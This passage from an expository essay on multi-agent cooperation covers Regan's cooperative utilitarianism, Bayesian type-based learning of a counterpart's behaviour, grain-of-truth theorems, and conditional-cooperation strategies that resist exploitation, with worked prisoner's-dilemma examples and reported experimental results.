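1. Suppose a theory tells agents only which acts to perform. For each thing Poof might do, the theory makes at least one of Whiff's two acts acceptable, and Whiff satisfies it by performing any acceptable act. The same goes for Poof.
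2. Suppose the theory is also adaptable. Then any agent that satisfies it does the best it can given the other's act. (This holds even when both satisfy it, because no single agent can improve on the best joint result by acting differently.)
3. If Poof does not push, Whiff does best by not pushing, so that is Whiff's only acceptable act.
4. Likewise, if Whiff does not push, Poof's only acceptable act is not pushing.
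5. So if neither pushes, both satisfy the theory, and the payoff is 6.
6. But an adaptable theory guarantees 10 when both satisfy it. The suppositions contradict each other, so no theory that tells agents only which acts to perform is adaptable.

Better calculation doesn't remove the difficulty. Regan imagines that everyone is told to use an effortless, infallible procedure for finding the act that act utilitarianism requires. Whiff and Poof could both use it correctly and still get 6, because not pushing is the right answer for each of them when the other does not push. Similarly, two programs with perfect knowledge of each other's acts could each compute the best response and still get the worse result.

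The proof does not rule out theories that meet only one of the two demands. One such theory could tell each agent to choose the act that would be best if everyone chose it. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, traces this idea to three sources, including Kant's categorical imperative and "superrationality", the view that agents in the same position who reason correctly will reach the same answer. Under this rule, Whiff and Poof both push, and neither needs to know how likely the other is to push. But an agent that follows the rule also pushes when its counterpart never does, and gets 0 instead of the 6 it would get by not pushing.

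The rule can fail even when every player follows it, if several actions tie for best. In one of Istrate's games, two players earn 5 each if they pick the same one of two equally good actions. If they pick different ones, one earns 1 and the other earns 2, which is the worst result in the game for both. The loss can grow quickly with the number of players. When *k* players choose at random among *r* equally good actions, their expected payoff can fall to as little as 1/*r*^(*k*−1) of the best possible payoff, which is 1/81 for five players and three actions.

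### Cooperative utilitarianism

Regan's own theory, *cooperative utilitarianism*, meets both demands by requiring more than an act. Each agent ought to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best results possible, given how the non-cooperators behave.

An agent starts out willing to cooperate. It then identifies the other agents that are willing to cooperate, understand the situation and have correctly identified who else is cooperating. Next, it determines how everyone else is behaving, or how they would respond to what the cooperators do. It works out the cooperators' best combination of acts given that behaviour, then does its own part.

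If Whiff and Poof both satisfy the theory, they recognise each other and push. If Poof is selfish and doesn't push, Whiff finds nobody to cooperate with and doesn't push either, which secures 6. Whiff is then following act utilitarianism.

The proof does not apply here, because the theory also requires certain attitudes and correct beliefs. Two willing agents do not satisfy the theory if they hold back because each mistakes the other for a non-cooperator. Agents can also both push without cooperating. If Poof is selfish and pushes only because it misunderstands its own interests, the payoff is 10, but on Regan's account neither agent has cooperated.

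The theory may seem circular, because whether Whiff counts as a cooperator depends on whether it has identified Poof correctly, which depends on whether Poof has identified Whiff correctly. Regan avoids this circularity with a detailed decision procedure that has a finite number of steps. Agents who follow it identify all the others who follow it, and no one else. Regan admits that the procedure would be very hard to apply in most cases and presents it only to show that such a theory is logically possible.

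Regan argues that Whiff needs to know only that Poof will act on its own conclusion about the best joint plan, since Whiff can work out that plan for itself. This answers the objection that Whiff must know in advance whether Poof will push, in which case act utilitarianism would have been enough.

Sobel (1985), in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, raises a more damaging objection. Sobel thinks that, for any single agent in any situation, the acts that satisfy act utilitarianism are the same ones that could be part of satisfying Regan's theory, cooperative utilitarianism. If so, once Poof's behaviour is fixed, Regan's theory never directs Whiff to a different act than act utilitarianism does, and it does not solve coordination problems that act utilitarianism leaves unsolved. Sobel accepts that the theories differ when everyone satisfies them, since only Regan's then guarantees a payoff of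 10. This difference supports using Regan's theory as a standard for judging groups, but it is less helpful to a program that has to choose one act.

Sobel also points to Earl Conee's simpler way to meet both demands, which is to place obligations on groups as well as on individuals. If neither agent pushes, the pair has failed in its duty even though each agent has done its own. Conee's proposal explains what went wrong, but a program that controls only one button cannot carry out the pair's duty by itself.

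### Recognising a cooperator

Regan's guarantee covers only agents that identify each other correctly, by whatever means. A designer can give a program the procedure but not correct beliefs about strangers. If Whiff wrongly takes Poof for a cooperator and pushes alone, the payoff is 0. If each wrongly takes the other for a non-cooperator, they get 6. Sobel adds that adherents of the theory could even believe, correctly, that the other will not cooperate. Regan can reply that such agents have not satisfied the theory, but they still get 6.

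Regan says relatively little about practice but agrees with the economist Roy Harrod that a rough idea of who is cooperating is enough. How rough it can be depends on the payoffs. Suppose Whiff is 80 per cent sure that Poof is willing to cooperate, but thinks a willing Poof has only a 40 per cent chance of recognising that Whiff is willing too. If Poof pushes only when it is willing and recognises that Whiff is, the chance that it pushes is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Pushing has the higher expected value for Whiff only if that chance is above 0.375, so Whiff should not push, even though Poof is probably willing. If the chance of recognition were 50 per cent, the chance that Poof pushes would be 0.40 and Whiff should push.

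## Can an agent learn what kind of counterpart it faces?

Whether Whiff should push depended on two figures: the chance that Poof was willing to cooperate and the chance that Poof would recognise Whiff's willingness. In a single meeting, Whiff can only guess them. An agent that deals with the same counterpart many times can revise its guesses in light of what the counterpart does. One common way to do this is the type-based method, which Stefano Albrecht, Jacob Crandall and Subramanian Ramamoorthy analyse in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*. It has four steps:

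1. Before play starts, someone draws up a list of types, or complete hypotheses about the counterpart's behaviour. An expert can write them by hand, or software can generate them from the rules of the game or from records of past dealings.
2. The agent gives each type a prior probability.
3. After each move, the agent compares what the counterpart did with what each type predicted, and shifts probability towards the types that predicted it best.
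4. The agent works out how well each of its own actions would do against each type, weights the results by the types' probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average. It then returns to step 3.

Since a type specifies how a counterpart would choose after every possible history, the agent can plan for situations it has never met. The types here describe only how a counterpart chooses, and estimating a teammate's abilities is a separate problem.

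### The game and the algorithm

Albrecht and colleagues define the setting as a *stochastic Bayesian game*, which has these parts:

- a finite set of states, including an initial state and terminal states that end the game
- a set of players, each with a finite set of actions and a set of possible types
- for each player, a payoff function *u* and a strategy function π, which gives the probability of each action for every type and history
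- a transition function *T*, which gives the probability that a joint action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*
- a type distribution, which assigns types to the players at each step

Each player sees the states, the actions and its own type, but not the other players' types. The agent knows everything else about the game except which types the others can have and how likely each type is.

The algorithm for playing this game is *Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination*, or HBA. With a single counterpart *j*, the agent's belief in type θ after history *H* is

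$$\Pr(\theta \mid H) = \frac{L(H \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} L(H \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

where *P* is the prior and *L* measures how well the type fits the history. The expected payoff of the agent's action *a<sub>i</sub>* in state *s* is then

$$E_s^{a_i}(H) = \sum_{\theta} \Pr(\theta \mid H) \sum_{a_j} \pi_j(H, a_j, \theta)\, Q_s^{(a_i,a_j)}(H)$$

$$Q_s^{a}(H) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[u_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a_i'} E_{s'}^{a_i'}(\langle H,a,s'\rangle)\right]$$

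The first of these two lines averages over the types and the counterpart's possible moves. The second adds the immediate payoff to the value of the best continuation, which the discount factor γ scales down. HBA takes the action with the highest *E* and breaks ties at random.

The formula uses the beliefs the agent would hold after each imagined future, so the value of an action includes the value of what the agent might learn from it. HBA therefore needs no separate rule for when to experiment, provided its list of types includes the counterpart's true type and it plans far enough ahead.

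Planning ahead takes a lot of computation. If two players have two actions each, a ten-round plan covers about a million possible sequences of play, and a third player raises the number to about a billion. Practical planners stop at a fixed depth or examine only a random sample of futures.

### What it costs to test a counterpart

Suppose an agent playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma thinks its counterpart is equally likely to be an unconditional cooperator, a tit-for-tat player or a defector. It assumes that each type departs from its rule 10 per cent of the time. The agent cooperates twice, and so does its counterpart. An unconditional cooperator or a tit-for-tat player would do this with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a defector with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability that the counterpart is a defector drops to 0.01/1.63, or about 0.6 per cent, but the other two types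 remain equally likely.

More cooperation can't break the tie, because the two types behave identically towards an agent that cooperates. Only a defection can separate them. If the agent defects in the third round, the reply comes in the fourth, and the beliefs change as follows (assuming that the counterpart also cooperates in the third round, before it has seen the defection):

| Type | At first | After two cooperative moves | If the reply is cooperation | If the reply is defection |
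|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 33.3% | 49.7% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 33.3% | 49.7% | 10.0% | 89.9% |
| Defector | 33.3% | 0.6% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A selfish agent can gain far more from this test than it can lose. With Axelrod's payoffs and a 90 per cent chance of another round each time, constant cooperation earns 27 points on average against either type. If the counterpart is an unconditional cooperator, the agent can raise this to 46 by defecting for the rest of the game. If the counterpart plays tit-for-tat, defecting once and then returning to cooperation earns 26.7, a loss of only 0.3.

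The agent loses much more from the test if tit-for-tat is replaced by an unforgiving type, which cooperates until the agent's first defection and then defects for good, apart from its 10 per cent of errors. The test then ends cooperation permanently, and the agent can earn at most 17.2 instead of 27. An agent with only tit-for-tat on its list would expect to lose 0.3 but would actually lose about 10.

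Even an agent that considers the unforgiving type possible may choose to defect. If the only other possibility is an unconditional cooperator, a selfish agent does better on average by defecting as long as the unforgiving type's probability is below about 0.66. At even odds it should defect, which leads to lasting mutual defection half the time. An impartial agent has no reason to test its counterpart, because cooperating maximises the players' combined payoff against all of these types.

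### Three ways to update beliefs

The calculation above multiplied the probabilities of the observed moves under each type. Albrecht and colleagues call the result the *product posterior* and compare it with two alternatives that suit counterparts whose types change.

The product posterior works when the counterpart keeps one type throughout. If that type is on the list and every listed type has a positive prior, the agent's predictions of future play eventually become arbitrarily accurate. The agent may still never identify the type. In one example, the counterpart cooperates as long as the agent does, but when the agent defects, the counterpart may switch to permanent defection, with probability 0.1 under one type and 0.5 under the other. If the agent defects once and the counterpart switches immediately, the second type's probability rises from one half to five sixths and stays there,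 because both types always defect after the switch.

Multiplying the probabilities of observed actions fails when the counterpart's type changes during play. Suppose a coin toss each round decides whether the counterpart is a type that always plays A or one that always plays B. Once the agent has seen both actions, the product for each type includes a zero, so both likelihoods are zero and the belief formula divides zero by zero.

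The *sum posterior* adds the probabilities instead, and in this case it learns the correct half-and-half distribution. But it can fail where the product posterior succeeds. If the counterpart always plays A, and the alternative type plays A or B with equal probability, each A adds 1 to the true type's score and 0.5 to the other's, so the agent's belief in the true type settles at two thirds. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the right distribution if, on average over time, the types stop choosing the same actions as one another and stop acting randomly.

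The three types in the prisoner's dilemma meet neither condition. If the counterpart is an unconditional cooperator and the agent always cooperates, the sum posterior assigns the defector a probability of about 10 per cent however long they play, while under the product posterior this probability falls towards zero.

When an agent faces several counterparts, their types may also be linked. Suppose two counterparts each play A or B equally often but never play the same one at the same time. The sum posterior treats them separately and gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, although two of them never happen. The *correlated posterior* scores whole combinations, and an agent using it learns the true pattern under the same two conditions as with the sum posterior. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of players, because every combination of types needs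 its own score. Five counterparts with ten possible types each have 100,000 combinations.

### First guesses can matter after the agent knows the answer

Albrecht and colleagues tested whether an agent's prior matters if the agent will soon identify its counterpart. They used 78 two-player games with two actions per player, which cover every distinct way for the players to rank the four outcomes without ties. The players have the same favourite outcome in 21 of the games and different favourites in the other 57.

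HBA played each game with a list of ten types that always included the true one. It faced a randomly generated type for 100 rounds, and two kinds of learning opponent for 10,000 rounds each. The learning opponents kept statistics on HBA's past actions and played a best response to them. The researchers compared ten ways of setting the prior, and repeated everything with three methods of generating types.

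HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and usually within 20. Even so, the prior had statistically significant effects on HBA's payoffs long afterwards. Different priors led to different opening moves, the counterpart adapted to those moves, and play sometimes settled into a pattern that HBA didn't plan far enough ahead to escape.

Planning further ahead reduced the prior's effect in some settings and increased it in others. The prisoner's dilemma example suggests why it can increase. An agent that plans one round ahead defects whatever it believes, so its prior makes no difference. An agent that plans several rounds ahead takes retaliation into account, and its prior affects how likely it thinks retaliation is.

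Some priors also helped consistently. One method favoured the types against which HBA could earn most in the first five rounds, which tended to raise HBA's payoff. Another favoured the types that would themselves earn most when HBA played its best against them, which tended to raise the counterpart's payoff, the total payoff and the fairness of the result. Neither method used evidence about the actual counterpart. Albrecht and colleagues interpret this as a form of optimism, in which the agent starts as if the counterpart were of a convenient type and quickly corrects itself if it isn't. It can correct itself quickly only if the true type is on its list, as it always was in these experiments.

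### Finishing a task with the wrong types

An agent can sometimes succeed even when all its types are wrong. In another of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, the counterpart alternates between left and right, and the agent completes the task as soon as it makes the same choice as the counterpart. One of the agent's two types always goes right, and the other repeats the pattern left, right, right. Both are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" in the second round, so the agent finishes by then whatever it believes.

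If the agent has a single type that alternates in the opposite order, starting with right, the agent predicts the wrong side every round, always moves to that side and never finishes, though it expects success each time. Albrecht and colleagues call a list of types *critical* if it can make the agent keep choosing for ever actions that it believes could finish the task, when only other actions would.

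To say what an uncritical list guarantees, they compare the agent with an ideal version of itself that always knows the true types:

| If the list is uncritical and the agent only | then |
|---|---|
| takes actions that really could lead to completion | it has some chance of finishing whenever the ideal agent has |
| enters states that the ideal agent might also enter | it is certain to finish whenever the ideal agent is |
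| takes actions that the ideal agent might also take | it is as likely to finish as the ideal agent, if neither prefers to finish sooner |

The strongest guarantee is that the agent is as likely as the ideal agent to finish within any given number of steps. This holds if the two processes are *probabilistically bisimilar*, meaning that their states can be grouped so that both move between groups with the same probabilities. Standard software for verifying programs can check this property.

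These conditions refer to the true types, so a designer can check them in advance only for counterparts whose behaviour is known. For an unknown counterpart, Albrecht and colleagues suggest adding a type that learns the counterpart's behaviour from observation. If that type eventually becomes accurate, the agent escapes the trap. The guarantees also cover only whether the agent completes a task, not how much it earns along the way.

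### Testing whether a type is true

An agent can't learn from its beliefs alone that its whole list of types is wrong, because those beliefs only measure how likely each listed type is relative to the others. If "cooperates except for 10 per cent errors" is the only type on the list, its probability stays at 100 per cent even if the counterpart defects in five rounds out of ten. A statistical test can detect the problem. A counterpart of that type would defect five or more times in ten rounds only about once in 600 cases, so the agent has good grounds for rejecting the type.

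Counting actions works here because the type predicts the same thing every round. Most types change their predictions with the history, so Albrecht and colleagues use a more general method. At each step, the program draws an imaginary action from the hypothesised type, then scores the imaginary and real actions by how well they fit the type's predictions. It then generates many more imaginary sequences to estimate how much such scores differ by chance. It rejects the type if a difference as large as the observed one would rarely occur by chance (they use a threshold of 1 per cent).

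The first trials of the test used counterparts whose action probabilities varied randomly from round to round, regardless of what the agent did. In 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 rounds each, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one, the test's accuracy was often close to 100 per cent. It took less than 10 milliseconds per round. A score based only on how often each action occurred was poor at detecting wrong hypotheses, because the frequencies of any two random behaviours even out in the end. Adding another score largely solved this.

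The test was less reliable when counterparts reacted to the agent. It still rarely rejected a true type, but it often failed to reject a false one. This is because, as in the prisoner's dilemma example, the agent sees only the reactions its own moves provoke. If it always cooperates and wrongly believes that a tit-for-tat player is an unconditional cooperator, it will observe nothing that contradicts the belief. Accuracy improved considerably when the agent acted at random, which provoked a wider range of reactions, but doing this against a stranger could mean many damaging defections.

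A fraudster who pays for five small orders so that they can steal the sixth exploits the same gap, because there is no evidence for the test to use against the "reliable customer" type until the goods are gone.

When an agent rejects its types, Albrecht and colleagues suggest that it draw up a new list of types or fall back on a cautious rule such as maximin. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, the players frequently test their hypotheses about their opponents against recent actions, and adopt a new hypothesis whenever one fails.

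### When the counterpart is learning too

The types so far had fixed rules, but a counterpart may also be trying to predict what the agent will do. Boutilier (1996), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, gives a simple example in which two agents can each go left or right and want to end up in the same place. Each counts the other's past moves, starting with one imaginary move in each direction, and goes where it expects the other to go.

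Suppose that in the first round A goes left and B goes right. A now expects B to go right, and B expects A to go left, so they swap sides and miss each other again. Each has now seen the other go left once and right once, so both choose at random and have another even chance of meeting. Once they meet, they stay together. Until then, they can meet only every other round, so one pair in eight has still not met after five rounds. Although both agents have the same goal, each one's model of the other is wrong from the start, because it assumes a fixed strategy when the other is adjusting to it.

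Learning is harder if the agents cannot see each other's choices. In a second version, an agent that tries to go left ends up on the right one time in ten, and the other agent sees only where it ends up. Boutilier adapted the counting method to use the likelihood of each possible choice, and found that the adapted method generally brought the agents together much more reliably than Bayesian updating from simple priors.

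A more ambitious approach is to model the counterpart's beliefs. In 2005, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced *interactive partially observable Markov decision processes*, or I-POMDPs, for agents that are uncertain about the state of the world and about each other's types and choices. The agent receives noisy signals instead of seeing states and actions directly. A type can include the counterpart's own beliefs, which may be about the agent's beliefs, and so on. Each level of nesting multiplies the computation required. If each level allows for ten possible models, three levels give 1,000 combinations, before any planning for future rounds. Albrecht and colleagues avoid much of this computation by assuming that everyone can see the states and actions. An agent can also avoid it by following a rule for cooperating that doesn't require a full model of the counterpart.

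### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Two learners can come to predict each other under certain conditions. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who repeat a game indefinitely. Each knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses whatever maximises its expected long-run payoff. If their beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in use, the players eventually predict future play accurately, and their behaviour comes arbitrarily close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

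Beliefs are "compatible" with the true strategies if every event that has a positive probability under those strategies also has a positive probability under each player's beliefs. This holds if each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy its opponent is actually using. In a 1990 working paper with the same title, Kalai and Lehrer called this a *grain of truth*.

Accurate prediction here covers only what the counterpart will actually do, not how it would have reacted if the agent had acted differently. An agent that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player can correctly predict cooperation forever without learning that the player would retaliate if it defected.

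The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which strategy of this kind it faces, its best response is another strategy of the same kind. Each player therefore has a grain of truth. According to Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two either cooperate forever or eventually start defecting and never stop. In the second case, each correctly predicts that the other will defect, so it has no reason to switch to cooperating.

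The condition is also fragile. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that it fails when tit-for-tat is added to this list of strategies, because the best response may no longer be on the list. With Axelrod's payoffs, for example, if the chance of another round is between a quarter and two thirds, the best response to tit-for-tat is to alternate between defection and cooperation, which none of the listed strategies does. Adding the alternating strategy would in turn create new best responses. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

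### Matching pennies and the limits of prediction

Several results suggested that the problem might have no interesting solution. The difficulty appears in matching pennies, a game in which players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins a point if the coins match, and B wins a point if they differ. A player who can predict the other's move with certainty can win the round. Only one player can win, so if neither randomises, they cannot both predict correctly and respond well. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each player chooses heads with probability one half, so neither can predict the other's move better than chance.

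In papers of 1997 and 2005, John Nachbar turned this tension into a general result. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise it as four properties that a set of strategies cannot all have at once:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- Simple changes to a strategy in the set, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the set.
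- For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set also has a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomising one gives more than some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a strategy in the set that is close to a best response.

The result applies to repeated games like matching pennies, where the best action in each round depends on what the opponent does. It does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is the best action in each round whatever the opponent does.

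Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a similar conclusion when players are unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose every payoff in matching pennies shifts by a small random amount. A player that maximises its expected payoff randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. With the usual payoffs, this happens when it believes its opponent will show heads with probability exactly one half. If matching on heads is worth 1.01 to A instead of 1, A's belief must be 1/2.01, or about 0.4975, for it to randomise. Since the shift can be any real number in a range, the chance that A's belief ever falls exactly on the required value is zero.

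In Foster and Young's model, perfectly rational players don't randomise, so each one's next move is in principle predictable. But if one player learned to predict the other, it would change its own play to take advantage, which would spoil the other's predictions. Foster and Young show that whatever learning rule the players use, their predictions stay substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds. The result applies to perfectly rational opponents and doesn't rule out an agent learning to predict a simple program such as tit-for-tat.

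### A set of strategies that contains its own best responses

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoided these results by using a theoretical device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability greater than a given number. Such questions normally lead to paradox. For example, if a program asks which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produces the other, any definite answer is wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the number in the question. In this example, it gives each answer half the time, so the program produces each output half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers.

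The same device prevents an infinite regress in which A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on. Each player queries the oracle about the other instead of running the other's program. The resulting set of strategies includes every strategy an ordinary computer program could follow, as well as the best responses to beliefs about the whole set.

Wyeth and colleagues explain how this avoids the impossibility results. The set lacks the third of Nachbar's properties, because it includes strategies that randomise in ways no deterministic strategy in the set can follow. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply because it assumes payoffs can shift by arbitrary real numbers, which this setting doesn't allow. The oracle can also make heads and tails worth exactly the same to a player, so players do randomise.

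A grain of truth is still not enough if the agent doesn't know what game it is in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that they have an opponent. One repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds. The other always shows heads and wins one third. Either could win every round by changing its play, but each starts out almost certain that departing from its pattern would earn it no reward from then on, so neither tries it and learns that this belief is wrong.

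One solution is *Thompson sampling*. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes it try things that a pure maximiser would consider too risky. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1, even if none of them knows the game at the start. This experimentation would be disastrous against a counterpart that never forgives. The result still holds in that case only because it judges each agent's play against what the agent can still achieve, ignoring opportunities it has already destroyed.

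In their 2025 paper, Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 version concentrated on unknown games and did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and simply maximise their expected payoff. They supply the proof and show that the players need not know their opponents are also Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up showing heads about half the time, even without being told to randomise.

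Neither paper offers a program that a designer could run against strangers. The oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning a computer can produce better and better approximations to it but can never determine how close the current one is. The theorems also give no useful bound on how long learning will take. In addition, all players must consult the same oracle, so that they get the same answers where its definition leaves them open. This assumption is harder to satisfy when the agents are strangers. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify in general, but speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

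## How can an agent cooperate with strangers without being exploited?

Tit-for-tat protects an agent against exploitation without a detailed model of its counterpart, but the agent has to see every move the counterpart makes and know whether it was cooperative. Two programs that fish the same lake from opposite shores may each see only their own catch. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) presents a rule for such cases. An agent that follows it looks only at its own rewards, cooperating while its average reward so far is high enough and defecting while it isn't.

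Here, a "consequentialist" agent is one that judges its counterpart by results. It need not predict the outcome of each of its own moves and pick the best.

### The threshold

The agent starts with two policies, or complete plans for playing the game. If both players follow the cooperative policy, their combined reward is as high as possible. The defecting policy pursues the agent's own reward alone. Let ρ<sub>CC</sub> be the agent's long-run average reward when both players cooperate, and ρ<sub>CD</sub> its average when it cooperates and the counterpart defects. The agent cooperates while its average reward is above

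$$T = (1-\alpha)\rho_{CC} + \alpha\rho_{CD}$$

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. With Axelrod's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns 3 a round and cooperating with a defector earns 0. If α is 0.1, the threshold is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7.

The agent can apply this rule without a list of counterpart types, but it must know the game well enough to calculate what cooperation and exploitation would each earn it. An error in its transition model can therefore lead it to punish a cooperator or tolerate a cheater.

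### Two guarantees

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove a theorem about this rule under the following assumptions:

- Whatever policies the players follow, their long-run average rewards do not depend on the starting state.
- If there are several cooperative policies, any of one player's works with any of the other's.
- Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium and leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation.
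- Against a constant cooperator, a player that sometimes defects earns at least as much as one that never does.

The first assumption matters most because it rules out early events that permanently change the players' prospects. It fails in the story of the ant and the grasshopper, where an agent that starves can never earn anything again. It also fails for an online shop that a single large theft could bankrupt.

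An agent can lose rewards by switching too often between cooperating and defecting. Suppose cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right. An agent that keeps switching ends up in the middle and earns nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest using one threshold for starting to defect and a higher one for returning to cooperation, so that the agent switches less often.

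Under these assumptions, the theorem gives two guarantees in the long run:

1. If the counterpart always cooperates, both players' average rewards approach those of mutual cooperation.
2. If the counterpart's behaviour leaves the agent with a long-run average below *T*, the counterpart earns no more on average than it would from mutual defection.

The proof of the first guarantee starts from the fact that the agent averages at least ρ<sub>CC</sub> against a constant cooperator, even if it sometimes defects. Since ρ<sub>CC</sub> is above the threshold *T*, the agent builds a growing surplus over the total reward it needs to stay above *T*. Each round's reward is bounded, so a run of bad luck can reduce this surplus by only a limited amount. Once the surplus is large enough, the agent almost certainly stays above *T*, and both players cooperate from then on.

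The second guarantee is simpler to prove. If the agent's average settles below *T*, it stays below *T* after some round. The agent defects from then on, and the counterpart can't do better than to defect too, because mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium.

Peysakhovich and Lerer call this second result "Defecting Doesn't Pay", but it doesn't cover a counterpart that defects rarely enough to keep the agent cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma example, a counterpart that defects in slightly less than one round in ten keeps the agent's average payoff just above 2.7, so the agent keeps cooperating. The counterpart then averages almost 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. Reducing α to 0.01 cuts the possible gain from 0.2 to 0.02 a round, but it also makes the agent more likely to mistake bad luck for defection.

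### How long a defector can go undetected

Suppose the counterpart cooperates for 20 rounds and then starts to defect. The agent has earned 60 points. After two defections its average is 60/22, or 2.73, and after the third it is 60/23, or 2.61. The agent therefore starts to defect after the third defection. A longer record of cooperation gives the counterpart more room:

| Cooperative rounds | Defection that takes the average below 2.7 |
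|---|---|
| 20 | 3rd |
| 200 | 23rd |
| 2,000 | 223rd |

If the agent averages over the whole record, a counterpart can defect once for every nine rounds it cooperates without being punished. A fraudster could exploit this by paying promptly for small orders before stealing a large one. If the agent averaged only its last 20 rounds, it would react to the second defection however long the record. But when rewards are random, a short average sometimes drops below the threshold by chance, so the agent would keep occasionally punishing counterparts that always cooperate.

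The rule also allows a counterpart to make amends, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". If the counterpart cooperates immediately after its third defection, while the agent is defecting, the agent earns 5, which raises its average to 65/24 (about 2.71), and the agent cooperates again. If both players defect for ten rounds first, the counterpart has to cooperate nine times in a row to restore cooperation.

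Two agents that both follow the rule may be unable to recover this way. If accidents push both averages below the threshold, both agents defect, each earns 1 a round, and the averages keep falling. The first guarantee doesn't rule this out, because neither agent cooperates unconditionally. The second applies, but it only limits each agent to what mutual defection would earn it.

### Fishery

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the rule in 2017 with neural networks that learned to play by trial and error. In their game Fishery, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake, each on a five-by-five grid, and cannot see across it. Fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature fish 3, so an agent cooperates by leaving young fish to mature for the other agent.

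The researchers trained 50 pairs of agents. Agents rewarded only for their own catch learned to take every fish, while those rewarded for the combined catch learned to leave the young ones. These became the defecting and cooperative policies, respectively.

The agent simulated 32 games between two cooperators and 32 between a cooperator and a defector. Because a cooperative pair may have a poor catch by chance in a game of limited length, the agent set its threshold using a low percentile of the results from mutual cooperation instead of the average. In one example, it used the tenth percentile, with α at 0.05. In games of 1,000 steps, agents following the rule cooperated with cooperators, did well with each other and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

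### Judging moves by their expected effects

The same researchers had already built an agent that judges each move as it happens. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, called its strategy *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*. It works as follows:

1. The agent compares the counterpart's move with the one the cooperative policy would have made.
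2. If they differ, it simulates the rest of the game many times from each move, assuming that both players cooperate afterwards. The difference in the counterpart's average reward is what the counterpart stood to gain from its move.
3. It adds up these gains. When the total passes a limit, it defects for just long enough to cost the counterpart more than it gained.
4. It then returns to cooperation.

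In the prisoner's dilemma, a counterpart that defects against a cooperator gains 2 points compared with mutual cooperation, and it loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. One round of punishment would only cancel the gain, so the agent defects for two. With the limit at zero, the agent reacts to the first defection, whether that comes after 20 cooperative rounds or 200. A constant defector can still exploit the agent each time the agent returns to cooperation. The defector then averages about 2.33 points per round (7/3), less than the 3 it could get by cooperating, and the agent averages 0.67.

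Comparing values also keeps agents from punishing each other for harmless differences in style. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in Coins, a game in which a player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is the other player's colour. Two copies of approximate Markov tit-for-tat scored 63 points each, close to the 68 scored by each of two constant cooperators. Two copies of a strategy that defected forever after any departure from the move it classed as cooperative scored only 2 each.

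### The Pong Player's Dilemma

An experiment compared the two strategies in a version of the video game Pong. When a player scores, that player gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so the best joint result is for nobody to score. In a riskier version, the player who concedes loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing, so the expected loss is still 2.

Two of their measures bear on exploitation. Safety is the agent's score against a defector minus the score that a defector would get in its place. Incentive is how much more a counterpart earns against the agent by always cooperating than by always defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer report these results:

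| Agent's strategy | Safety, ordinary | Incentive, ordinary | Safety, risky | Incentive, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −18.4 | −12.3 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Always defect | 0 | −18.4 | 0 | −22.6 |
| Consequentialist conditional cooperation | −4.6 | 3.3 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

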